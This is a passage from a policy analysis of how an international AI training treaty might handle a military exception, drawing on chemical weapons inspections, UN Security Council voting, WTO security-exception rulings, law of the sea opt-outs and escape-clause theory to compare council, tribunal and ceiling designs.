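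On 14 April 2018, a coalition led by the United States carried out airstrikes in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. In November 2026, the United Kingdom accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. It called for an independent OPCW investigation as the next step, to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

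Governments may hold back because of how the procedure works. The requesting state has to hand over information that may expose its spies. The accused state has days to clean up, and if inspectors then find nothing, it can present their report as proof of innocence. It can also demand an inspection in return. These reasons are inferred, but they would apply at least as strongly to AI, where the evidence is easier to move.

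Inspections also face practical obstacles. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not named the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had supplied no information on radio frequencies for them. A state that wanted to delay an inspection could exploit these gaps.

When governments are reluctant to act, inspectors can't act in their place. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) points out that the organisation's staff may not start an investigation on their own, even after credible allegations. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body's analysis can prompt the council to consider an inspection, but both council members must still agree.

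The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, though nobody can measure that. But each year without a request makes the first one look more like a grave accusation. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting the technical body request inspections and choose a few sites by lot every year. A state could then receive inspectors without anyone having accused it.

### When a permanent member is a party

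The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires nine votes for a substantive decision, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member can veto a decision by voting against it, but abstaining does not block it.

The same paragraph says that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), this duty applies only if the decision is substantive and falls under Chapter VI, which concerns the peaceful settlement of disputes, or under a related provision on regional bodies. There must also be a dispute, and a Council member must be a party to it. The duty doesn't apply to decisions under Chapter VII, which lets the Council impose sanctions or authorise force, so a permanent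 member can still veto such measures against itself.

Members have mostly ignored the rule. When Russia and Georgia fought in August 2008, Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* called it unlikely that anyone would invoke the rule. Its latest example was from 1960, when Argentina abstained in its dispute with Israel over the capture of Adolf Eichmann. Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* describes abstention as voluntary in practice and reports that open protests have come mostly from smaller states, such as Liechtenstein and New Zealand. On 25 February 2022, eleven members voted for a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Russia vetoed it. Kato's *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* (2025) argues for reviving the rule.

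The same problem has arisen under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors but lets members take complaints to the Security Council. In November 2022, Russia asked the Council to investigate its claims about American-supported biological laboratories in Ukraine. There is a strong argument that such a decision falls under Chapter VI, which requires parties to a dispute to abstain, but both Russia and the United States voted. The proposal failed with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions.

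The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule against disputants voting should be easier to apply than the Charter's, though no state has tested it. A request for a challenge inspection names both disputants, so it is clear which states cannot vote. Under the Charter, a member can deny that a dispute exists, or that it is a party, and then vote anyway. An AI treaty should therefore remove the votes of the state that sent the notice and the state that formally objected to it. State B could ask an ally to object in its place, but the ally would then lose its own vote, so State B's side would gain no votes.

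### What a council does well and badly

A council can act quickly. Its members already have diplomats in place, and the MIRI draft's deadlines are short enough for the council to question State A several times within a 60-day notice period. It can also meet in private, which State A would prefer if the discussion concerned weak points in its networks.

The council's decisions carry political weight because the governments that vote are the ones that would have to act on them. Under the MIRI draft, the council can respond to a violation by demanding extra monitoring, requiring a state to give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. States can also bargain for votes. If State B's allies worried mainly about unreported software flaws, State A could offer to report them within 30 days instead of 60 and perhaps win their support.

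Holding the council's meetings in private doesn't keep secrets from a rival state that takes part in them. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors must pass on to the council only what is relevant to the treaty, but the technical body's duty to share everything with the United States and China defeats this limit. The council may also invite other states to its discussions and show them sensitive information. The council should therefore see only the version of the notice meant for all parties.

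Bloc voting is harder to prevent. Governments often vote with their allies regardless of the evidence, or trade their votes for help on something unrelated. In the vote on the new model, State A lost by 8 to 5. If it had used a trade deal to get two uncommitted states to switch sides, it would have won by 7 to 6 with no change to the run.

Council members may disagree about whether anyone should establish the facts. At a meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council in March 2026, Russia's envoy demanded an end to the work of the team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks, according to TASS's *Russia calls for ending activities of OPCW Investigation and Identification Team*. He argued that the organisation had no authority to assign responsibility, and that the experts had not visited the site of a 2016 attack in Syria on which they had just reported.

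### Technical advice before the vote

A small panel of experts could examine the run before the council votes, much as specialists assess methyl bromide requests under the Montreal Protocol. Five people would probably be enough, none of them from State A or State B. They would read the inspectors' version of the notice and say publicly whether the data and methods fit the purpose, whether State A could do the job with less training, and whether a permitted model already finds 80% of the planted flaws.

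The panel could not say whether State A's security justified the run, because that is a political question. Members would also be hard to find, since few people understand large training runs and most of them have worked for a company or government with an interest in the result. An expert could leak what State A had shown the panel, though five experts bound to secrecy pose a smaller risk than fifteen delegations.

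A state with a veto could ignore the panel's advice. In a council without vetoes, the advice could persuade uncommitted governments that lack experts of their own. A treaty can give the advice more influence by making the panel's finding the default. The council would then need two thirds of its votes to stop a run that the panel found fitted its purpose, or to allow one that the panel found did not.

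With 13 voters, two thirds means nine votes. The panel would probably reject the new model, since military code would supply only a tiny part of its training data. State A would then have five votes and need four more, so its trade deal with two governments would no longer be enough. State B would face the same obstacle if the panel accepted the narrower run. The clause could read:

> 1. Within 10 days after the notice period begins, any State Party may refer the planned run to the Council.
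> 2. A panel of five experts, none of them a national of the invoking or the referring State, shall report within 20 days whether the data, methods and amount of training fit the stated purpose.
> 3. The Council shall vote within 10 days after the report. The invoking and the referring State have no vote.
> 4. If the panel finds that the run fits its purpose, the run may begin unless two thirds of the members entitled to vote decide to stop it. Otherwise it may begin only if two thirds of them approve.
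> 5. Any State Party or the technical body may request an inspection of any site. The State concerned shall admit inspectors within 24 hours after the Council receives the request, unless three quarters of all Council members object within the first 12 hours. The requesting and the inspected State have no vote.

These deadlines add up to 40 days and leave 20 days before training starts. A run in response to a particular attack needs only seven days' notice, so the treaty would have to shorten the deadlines to about two, three and two days. The experts would then have time to do little more than check the arithmetic.

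The council could also vote on extensions by simple majority, again without the states in the dispute. State B could not block an extension alone, which answers part of State A's objection to letting other states decide how long it keeps the model.

Paragraph 4 gives the experts considerable power, because their finding stands if the council is divided or never votes. Governments will therefore fight over who appoints them. The treaty should have the parties agree on a list of perhaps thirty experts before any dispute arises, and then draw the five for each case from it by lot.

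## Referring a disputed use to a court or panel

State B can lose a council vote because of a trade deal unrelated to State A's training run. For a ruling on whether the run is lawful, it needs the treaty to provide for dispute settlement. How far judges may review a military decision depends mostly on the exact wording of the exception.

### Three wordings of one clause

Judges could examine four things about State A's run: whether the flaws in its networks exist, whether the training relates to repairing them, whether so much training is necessary, and whether State A is acting in good faith, meaning that it honestly believes what it claims. Compare three versions of the same exception:

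> 1. A State Party may carry out training that is necessary to repair flaws in its military networks.
> 2. A State Party may carry out training that it considers necessary to repair flaws in its military networks.
> 3. A State Party may carry out training if it considers that its military networks have flaws and that the training is necessary to repair them.

| Wording | Who decides whether the flaws exist | Who decides whether the training is necessary |
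|---|---|---|
| "is necessary" | Judges | Judges |
| "it considers necessary" | Judges | State A, in good faith |
| "if it considers that" | State A, in good faith | State A, in good faith |

Even if the treaty says "if it considers that", judges could still review State A's claim. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges states to perform treaties in good faith, so State A could not rely on flaws it knew did not exist. But State B would have to prove what officials in State A believed, and it would rarely have the evidence.

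The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has ruled on clauses with and without these words. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries allowed measures "necessary to protect" a state's essential security interests. The United States had mined Nicaragua's ports, attacked its oil installations and banned trade with it. In 1986 the court noted that the treaty referred to necessary measures, not to measures that a state considered necessary. It therefore decided for itself whether the American measures were necessary, and found that none were. In 2003 it applied a similar clause to American attacks on Iranian oil platforms and found that they were not necessary either.

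In Djibouti v. France, decided in 2008, Djibouti had asked France for the file of a criminal investigation into the death in Djibouti of a French judge, Bernard Borrel. Under a convention between them, a state could refuse such a request if it "considers" that helping was likely to harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. France refused because the file contained intelligence documents. The court accepted that France had very wide discretion, limited only by good faith, and that its reason fell within the clause. France lost on a smaller point, because the convention also required a state to give reasons for refusing and France had not sent Djibouti any. The court could enforce the duty to give reasons even though it left France wide discretion over the refusal itself, which is a good argument for requiring reasons in the notice of an exempt run.

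### The security exception in trade law

Lawyers have argued most about Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governments negotiated in 1947 and which now belongs to the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its paragraph (a) lets a state withhold "any information the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests". Paragraph (b) lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", if the action falls into one of three groups:

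- (i) action "relating to fissionable materials or the materials from which they are derived"
- (ii) action "relating to the traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war", or to trade in other goods that supplies a military establishment
- (iii) action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations"

Paragraph (c) covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace.

An American delegate explained in 1947 that the agreement could not forbid measures needed purely for security, but that too broad an exception would let countries pass off commercial measures as security. The words "which it considers" leave unclear how much a state may decide for itself. They might apply only to "necessary", or also to the state's choice of its essential security interests. If they apply even to the three listed groups, the state would also decide whether there was an emergency.

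No panel ruled on whether it could review a state's use of a security exception until the WTO's *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). From January 2016, Russia required lorries and trains carrying Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan to enter through Belarus, with seals and registration cards, and it later banned some goods altogether. When Ukraine complained, Russia replied that it had acted in an emergency and that the panel had no power to examine that claim. The United States, as a third party, called the dispute "non-justiciable", meaning that judges had no legal standard by which to decide it.

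The panel disagreed with both. If each state could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, it reasoned, the list of three groups would serve no purpose, and a state's obligations would depend on nothing but its own will. It divided the decision between judges and the state as follows:

1. Judges decide whether a war or other emergency existed and whether the state acted during it. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough by themselves.
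2. The state chooses its essential security interests, but in good faith, and it has to describe them. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more specific it has to be.
3. Judges check that the measures are not implausible as a way to protect those interests.
4. The state alone decides whether the measures are necessary.

Russia told the panel very little, describing a "hypothetical" country with unrest near a neighbour's border, refugees and sanctions. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia's representative said he had used a hypothetical to avoid disclosing information, and pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's trade reports that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the UN General Assembly had already recognised an armed conflict. It also found that restricting traffic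 across the border was a plausible response to that conflict, so Russia won.

The panel also held that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency, so Russia could rely on a conflict that most governments blamed on Russia. An AI treaty with the same wording would let a state provoke a crisis and then invoke it to justify training a model. A drafter who uses the word "emergency" should therefore exclude emergencies that the invoking state has caused.

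WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019, according to *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. A year later, another panel found that Saudi Arabia had failed even the plausibility test. Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar and stopped a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. It had also failed to prosecute a pirate service that was copying the broadcaster's programmes. The panel accepted the hiring ban as a security measure, but could not see how tolerating piracy protected the country.

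### The steel and aluminium rulings

In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium on national security grounds. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a case, and the panels ruled against the United States in all four on 9 December 2022. In *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling*, Alexander (2023) sees the rulings' main effect as ending the idea that a state can invoke the national security exception whenever it likes.

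The United States based its argument on a worldwide surplus of steelmaking capacity that threatened domestic producers. Its evidence in the case brought by China (WTO 2022) included statements of concern by G7 leaders and by members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The panel was not persuaded that the surplus affected international relations in the way that a war or comparable emergency does. It therefore found that the tariffs broke trade rules and recommended that the United States bring them into line.

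The United States had said from the start that it would not accept such a ruling. At a meeting in December 2018, it argued that a panel could only note that the United States had invoked Article XXI (United States, 2018). Hughes and Pearson report that it immediately dismissed the rulings as flawed and kept the tariffs.

The United States' best argument against review by panels is in *Statements by the United States* (2023), published by the Office of the US Trade Representative. It argued that governments have to anticipate threats, but the panels would let them act only once relations had broken down. This is a fair objection to the word "emergency", and it applies to AI too. A state that wants to repair its networks before an attack would have to wait under a clause limited to emergencies. The objection is much weaker against review itself, because a clause that permits repair in peacetime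 can still let judges decide whether the state is repairing anything.

On 26 January 2023, the United States (2023) notified the WTO that it was appealing. Appeals go to the WTO's Appellate Body, which once had three months to decide, as Terra Daily's *US appeals WTO verdicts on steel tariffs* explains. But the United States had refused since 2016 to agree to new members, and the body stopped functioning in December 2019. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can block a report indefinitely by appealing. According to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*, the United States has done this with every security case it has lost. China did the same after the United States won a case about China's retaliation against the steel tariffs. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) counted 25 disputes with appeals pending at the end of 2022.

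Two procedural rules caused this failure, not the wording of Article XXI. One lets any member block the appointment of judges, and the other suspends a ruling during an appeal. An AI treaty should have neither. The law of the sea convention avoids the first problem by letting the president of its permanent tribunal appoint arbitrators when a state refuses to choose any. To avoid the second, a ruling on a training run should bind immediately, even if the losing state appeals.

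### Compensation without a ruling on security

In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the United States proposed that WTO members adopt a binding interpretation of the security exception under which panels would no longer review security claims, according to International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024). A country harmed by a security measure could still bring a "non-violation" claim, arguing that the measure had deprived it of benefits it could expect from the agreement, whether or not the measure broke any rule. If it won, the other country could keep the measure but would have to negotiate an adjustment, which might include compensation such as lower tariffs on other goods.

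This idea is almost as old as the GATT. In 1947, Australia's delegate asked whether security measures would be exempt from dispute settlement. The American delegate answered that nobody could call such a measure a violation, but that a country harmed by it should be able to seek some redress. CSIS's *Straight to Rebalancing?* discusses how such claims could apply to national security measures today.

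The Trump administration returned to the subject in a report on WTO reform in December 2025 and a longer paper in March 2026, the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026). The 2026 paper also calls for a binding interpretation. Each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed, and a panel would only record that the member had invoked the exception. Because the paper's section on security does not mention non-violation claims, International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the administration still supports that remedy.

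Policy Interns' *Wishing to Overhaul* (2026) reports that relatively little came of the trade ministers' meeting later that month. Lowy Institute's *US has finally paid its WTO fees* warns that the American proposal would invite creative definitions of national security, which many countries already use to justify industrial policy.

Compensation without a ruling has some appeal for an AI treaty because judges would need to see only the size of State A's training run, not its secrets. But it is hard to decide what State A should give. Economists can estimate how much money a tariff costs exporters, whereas State B's loss is that its rival has a better model. State B would probably ask to train one of the same size, and there would then be two models above the limit.

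It would be safer to make State A give up future training, for example by subtracting any disputed training from its exempt allowance for the following year. Under the falling ceiling proposed earlier, an allowance of 10^25 FLOP drops to 3.3 × 10^24 in the second year, so a disputed run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would use up all of the second year's allowance. State A could still go ahead if it valued the run enough, so compensation should apply only to disputes about necessity. If it also applied to breaches of the ceiling, any state willing to compensate could exceed the ceiling.

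### The opt-out for military activities

A treaty can also let courts review its exception but allow states to refuse to be sued over military matters. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea generally lets one member take another to a court or tribunal without getting its consent again. Under Article 298(1)(b), however, a state may declare that it does not accept such proceedings for "disputes concerning military activities", though its obligations stay the same.

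China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom have made this declaration, as have Canada, Chile, Mexico, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States is not a member. When its Senate considered joining in 2004 and 2007, the committee in charge proposed a statement that each state alone decides whether its activities are military, which would have made the opt-out self-judging. States can also withdraw the opt-out. Argentina did so in October 2012, shortly after Ghana had detained an Argentine naval ship, and then sued Ghana.

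The convention does not define military activities, so tribunals have had to. China took no part in the case that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, but the tribunal still had to consider China's opt-out. China had built artificial islands on several reefs and had said repeatedly that they were for civilian purposes. In 2016 the tribunal accepted those statements and ruled on the construction. It declined to rule on a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal, where Chinese government ships, including naval vessels, faced Philippine marines on a grounded warship, because it considered that situation plainly military.

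The decisions in the cases between Ukraine and Russia depended on what the forces were doing. In November 2018, Russian forces fired on three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait and detained them with their 24 crew members. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided in May 2019 that it had to assess the activity objectively and could not rely on the type of ship alone. On a first look, it found the activity closer to law enforcement. In 2022, a separate arbitral tribunal examined the same events more fully and found instead that the confrontation at sea was military, but that what happened after the arrest was not. In 2020, another tribunal had considered a dispute over Ukraine's rights in the waters around Crimea and decided that the dispute's origin in an armed conflict was not enough for the opt-out to apply.

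The opt-out would severely weaken review of a military exception. China lost the opt-out's protection by calling the islands civilian, but State A has to call its run military to invoke the exception, so every invocation would come with an argument against review. State B could reply, as in the Crimea case, that a dispute about exceeding a FLOP limit does not become military just because soldiers guard the chips. It might win, but only after months of argument about jurisdiction. If states insist on an opt-out, the treaty should confine it to disputes about necessity and let states opt out only when they join. China made its declaration ten years after ratifying the convention, and a state that could do the same here would opt out just before its first disputed run.

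### State A's request under each standard

Suppose State A goes ahead with either its original plan for a new model or the narrower run that starts from a public model. The results below assume that the exception mentions only the repair of military networks and sets no limits of its own.

| What judges may review | New model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Narrower run, 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, connection and necessity | State A probably loses | State A probably wins |
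| Facts and plausible connection only | State A wins | State A wins |
| Good faith only | State A wins, unless State B can prove a pretext | The same |
| Nothing | State A wins | State A wins |

If judges may decide what is necessary, State A has trouble explaining why it needs five times as much training when a public model would give it a head start. It could call experts to say that the public model is inadequate, but the judges would then have to decide which side's engineers to believe. The narrower run is easier to defend, as long as tests confirm that permitted models still miss 60% of planted flaws.

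Under the test from Russia – Traffic in Transit, judges would find that the networks have flaws and that a model trained on code could plausibly repair them. They could not ask whether a smaller training run would be enough, so they would treat both requests the same way. If the clause also required an emergency, State A would probably lose on both requests in peacetime, because rivalry with State B is not an emergency.

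A review of good faith would matter mainly after the training run, because beforehand State B would have only its suspicions. If the records later showed that State A never tested the model on its own networks but used it every day on copies of State B's, judges could find that State A's stated purpose was a pretext.

This looks like a strong case for "is necessary", but armed forces are unlikely to accept that wording, and judges are not well placed to decide how secure a network should be. The treaty could instead let State A decide whether it needs to repair its networks, but state the limits proposed earlier for repair training, 10^24 FLOP and a public starting model, without the words "it considers". Judges could then reject the larger run by comparing its compute with the 10^24 FLOP ceiling, without assessing State A's defence needs. The exception should therefore use "it considers"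 only once, directly before "necessary", and should not apply it to the ceiling, the purposes, the notice or the end date.

### Judgments and interim orders against a 37-day run

Even a favourable standard helps little if the judgment arrives years later. The table shows the time from the application or first formal request to the judgment or panel report.

| Case | Decision | Days | Equivalent in 37-day runs |
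|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua v. United States | June 1986 | 809 | 22 |
| Djibouti v. France | June 2008 | 877 | 24 |
| Russia – Traffic in Transit | April 2019 | 933 | 25 |
| South China Sea | July 2016 | 1,267 | 34 |
| China's case on US steel and aluminium | December 2022 | 1,709 | 46 |

Ukraine waited 265 days just for its panel to be appointed. In that time, State A could have trained seven models one after another. An AI tribunal could avoid some of this delay by having standing judges and considering a narrower range of questions, but a judgment in 37 days would still be very fast by international standards.

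Courts can act sooner by making an interim order, which protects the parties' rights until the judgment. The ICJ ordered the United States to stop blocking access to Nicaragua's ports 31 days after Nicaragua applied. In the Kerch Strait case, the law of the sea tribunal took 39 days to order the release of the ships and sailors. In March 2022, the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine 18 days after Ukraine applied. The WTO has no procedure for interim orders.

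If State B applied on the first day of training, State A's model would be half trained when an order came 18 days later. After 31 days, State A would have done about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP of its planned 5 × 10^24, and after 39 days it would have finished. But with the 60-day notice period, State B could apply on the day the notice arrived, and even the slowest of the three orders would then come three weeks before training began. Only a run in response to a particular attack, with seven days' notice, would start before most courts could hold a hearing.

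An interim order could delay the run, or require State A to seal each partly trained copy and preserve its records. A mistaken order would leave State A's networks unrepaired for some weeks, which is usually better than an unlawful model that nobody can recall. But an order only helps if State A obeys it. Russia continued its invasion of Ukraine after being ordered to suspend it. It did return the Ukrainian sailors and ships it had been ordered to release, but only several months later, and it released the sailors as part of a prisoner exchange. In 1999, within about a day of Germany's application, the ICJ told the United States to postpone the execution of a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. Arizona executed him anyway. An order would therefore work best if inspectors were already at the site and could report within hours whether the chips had stopped.

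### Evidence that State B may not see

State A will not show State B a list of its own weaknesses. International courts have treated such secrets fairly leniently. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the United Kingdom refused to produce its naval orders because they were secret, and the ICJ drew no conclusion against it. Paragraph (a) of Article XXI lets a state decide for itself what to withhold, and Russia relied on this when it described its emergency in hypothetical terms. Russia didn't need to say much, because everyone could see the war on its border. Outsiders can't see the flaws in State A's networks, so if State A could also withhold the evidence, a court or panel would have no facts to review.

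The treaty could let State A keep evidence from State B but not from the tribunal. Judges and a few technical assistants would read it at the site and take nothing with them. They would already have the inspectors' version of the notice and could check whether State A's account had changed since. If State A refused to show them a document, they could assume the document supported State B's case.

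State B would then face a decision based on material it could not challenge. Some national courts, including British ones, appoint a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded side, but usually may not discuss the evidence with that side afterwards. A lawyer from a neutral country could do the same for State B, and might notice, for example, that State A had planted unusually difficult flaws to make the permitted models look bad. This would protect State B much less than an open trial, and State B may not trust the result if it loses. State A would have to accept that a few foreigners will learn where its networks are weak.

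### What judges can do after the run

If judges find a breach after training, they can order State A to hand over or destroy the model, but a breach can be hard to undo. China created about 12.8 million square metres of artificial land in the South China Sea in under three years, most of it while the tribunal was hearing the case, and it still has the islands. Destroying a model is easier than removing an island, but a model is also much easier to hide.

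Money has worked poorly when the loser was a powerful state. The ICJ decided in 1986 that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation, but never set the amount, because a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991. Losing future training would hurt State A more than a debt, and inspectors could enforce it at the chips. A clause on dispute settlement could read:

> 1. Any State Party may refer a notified or suspected exempt training run to the Tribunal. If a State does not choose a judge within five days, the President of the Tribunal shall choose one from the standing list.
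> 2. The Tribunal shall decide whether the run complies with the ceiling, the permitted purposes and their conditions, the notice and the time limits. It shall decide only whether the invoking State acts in good faith on the question of whether the training is necessary.
> 3. Within 15 days after a referral, the Tribunal may order the State to delay or stop the run, seal every copy of the model and preserve all records.
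> 4. The invoking State may withhold evidence from other Parties but not from the Tribunal.
> 5. If the run was unlawful, the State shall destroy the model, under inspection, and lose twice the amount of training used in the run from its future exempt allowance.
> 6. Rulings and orders bind from the day the Tribunal gives them, and an appeal does not suspend them. No State Party may exclude these disputes because they concern military activities.

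The council could still vote on the run, but its approval would not bind the judges on the matters in paragraph 2. For an attack with seven days' notice, 15 days is too long to wait, so the tribunal's president should be able to issue a temporary order alone within 48 hours.

Paragraph 5 doubles the loss because State A might otherwise treat an unlawful run as an advance on next year's allowance. Under the falling ceiling, State A would lose 10^25 FLOP of future exempt training for an unlawful run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Its allowances for all later years total only half of that (3.3 × 10^24, then 1.1 × 10^24, and so on), so it could never use the exception again.

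## Which designs states would sign

A tribunal can protect State B only if State A joins the treaty that creates it. Every limit on the military exception makes the treaty safer for its members but also gives some government a reason to stay out. To compare these effects, a drafter can combine the clauses into five packages, from loosest to strictest.

### Five packages

- Full exclusion leaves armed forces outside the treaty. They train what they like and declare nothing.
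- A notice-only exception is self-judging. A state may do any training it considers necessary for its defence, as long as it notifies the other members.
- A common ceiling lets all armed forces use up to 10^25 FLOP per model and per year, for any purpose and without giving reasons.
- The council package adds permitted purposes, notice and end dates to the ceiling, and lets a council stop a disputed run.
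- The court package has the same limits, but a tribunal settles disputes and its rulings bind.

No government is known to have commented on any of these packages, so the last column of the table is inferred from what governments have said and signed on related subjects.

| Package | Protection for State B | What inspectors see | Likely signatories (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | None against military training | Nothing at military sites | Any state willing to restrain its companies |
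| Notice-only exception | A warning, but no limit | At most, whether a run matches its notice | Nearly as many, including the United States |
| Common ceiling | A limit on size, whatever the purpose | Chips, their speed and their running time | China perhaps, the United States only after a change of policy, and most others |
| Council package | Limits on size, purpose and time, if the votes go State B's way | Also code, data, test results and the finished model's site | The United Kingdom, France and many states without large developers |
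| Court package | The same limits, with a binding ruling | The same, and judges see secret evidence | Mostly states that train no large models |

State A could train its new model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP under full exclusion, the notice-only exception or the common ceiling. If it used 40,000 chips instead of 4,000, it could perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 37 days, which the notice-only exception would permit but the ceiling would forbid. A council or a tribunal would probably stop the new model and allow the narrower run.

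### What it should cost to use an exception

Political scientists use the term "escape clause" for a rule that lets a state suspend a duty without leaving the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why governments put such clauses into trade agreements. In their model, two governments have agreed to keep trade open, but each sometimes faces sudden pressure from its own industries for protection. Neither can see how much pressure the other is under. Without an escape clause, a government under enough pressure breaks the agreement. If using the clause carries no penalty, a government will always claim to be under pressure. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that a clause with the right penalty makes agreements easier to reach and helps them last.

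For a military exception, the condition is:

value of an exempt run in an ordinary year < cost of invoking the exception < cost of withdrawing

Suppose an exempt run is worth 3 points to State A in an ordinary year and 12 in a serious crisis. Withdrawing from the treaty would leave it 10 points worse off, because it would face sanctions and lose its chips.

| Cost of invoking | Ordinary year | Crisis | Ten years with one crisis |
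|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invokes and gains 2 | Invokes and gains 11 | Ten exempt runs |
| 6 | Doesn't train, because it would lose 3 | Invokes and gains 6, against 2 from leaving | One exempt run |
| 11 | Doesn't train | Leaves and gains 2, against 1 from invoking | One withdrawal |

A treaty with no exception matches the last row, and the five states that left the Ottawa Convention fit that row fairly well. A notice-only exception is close to the first row, since a state can use it by sending little more than a vague letter. The common ceiling doesn't fit the theory, because states can use it up to the limit without penalty. State A would use its whole allowance every year, and if it needed more in a crisis, it could only withdraw.

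Review can also make a false claim cost more than an honest one:

cost of invoking = cost of disclosure and inspection + chance that reviewers reject the run × penalty

Suppose State A loses 4 points from disclosure and another 8 if reviewers reject its request. If they would reject an honest request one time in ten, State A's expected loss from making one is 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.8 points. If they would reject a false request seven times in ten, the expected loss is 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 9.6 points, which is more than State A would gain from a secret general-purpose model worth 7 points. The design works only if reviewers respond to the evidence. If State B's allies controlled the review and rejected eight in ten of State A's requests regardless of merit, even an honest request would carry an expected loss of 10.4 points, and State A would rather withdraw in a crisis.

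Rosendorff and Milner support their argument with a mathematical model, which they illustrate with trade rules. A tariff stops protecting an industry when the government lifts it, but State A keeps its AI model after the crisis. The burden on State A for using the exception should therefore recur for as long as it uses the AI model, which is one reason to require votes on extensions.

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) tests ideas like these on a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Treaties that deal with more uncertain subjects tend to be more flexible, for example by having a limited duration. Koremenos (2007) found that only about half of agreements provide for dispute settlement, which is more common where cooperation is harder, for instance because states are tempted to cheat. A training pause is uncertain and tempting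 to break, so on this evidence it should have both an escape clause and some form of review. But the sample contains only treaties that governments concluded, so it can't show how many negotiations failed because one side insisted on a court. It also records only what treaties provide for, which may differ from what states do.

### Why inspection can threaten the state it reassures

Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why rivals keep paying for arms races when both could save money by agreeing to limits. They answer that inspectors have to see enough to show that a state is complying, but what they see may also help a rival attack it. An agreement is possible only if:

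inspection needed to reassure the rival ≤ inspection the state can safely allow

If verifying a limit requires more access than a state can safely give, no treaty wording will help, even if both governments sincerely want limits. Coe and Vaynman study three cases: the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, the rivalry of the Cold War superpowers, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had reason to fear that inspectors' findings would reveal its weaknesses to its enemies. By their estimate, the three cases account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries. These cases are stronger evidence than a model alone, but three are too few to establish how often secrecy is the main obstacle, and none involved software.

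The packages differ greatly in how much inspection they need. Verifying the common ceiling reveals the size of State A's military clusters and probably their location, but nothing about flaws in its networks. Checks on permitted purposes also expose code, data and test results. The council and court packages therefore protect State B better, but State A may be unable to accept them safely. The earlier proposal to inspect the military data only after the repairs would reduce this problem.

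*Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, models the same difficulty for two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it complies with the restraint agreement, races openly or cheats in secret. A state that hasn't made its own industry transparent can't prove that it complies. Whether restraint is possible depends on the rival for which transparency is the greater burden, so RAND suggests reducing that burden with shared monitoring systems and hardware that can confirm compliance without exposing secrets.

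In RAND's model, verification also deters less as AGI approaches, because less time remains to punish cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating gains State A 12 points at once and other states have a 75% chance of detecting it. If they do, State A loses 2 points a year in lost cooperation until AGI arrives. The expected loss is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points a year, so the threat of punishment deters cheating only if AGI is more than eight years away. If governments expect AGI in three years, the expected loss is 4.5 points. A government that expects rapid progress therefore has less reason to trust a treaty that relies on later punishment, and more reason to want inspectors present from the first day of a training run.

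### What states have agreed about military AI

So far, governments have made political statements about how armed forces use AI. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The signatories included Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

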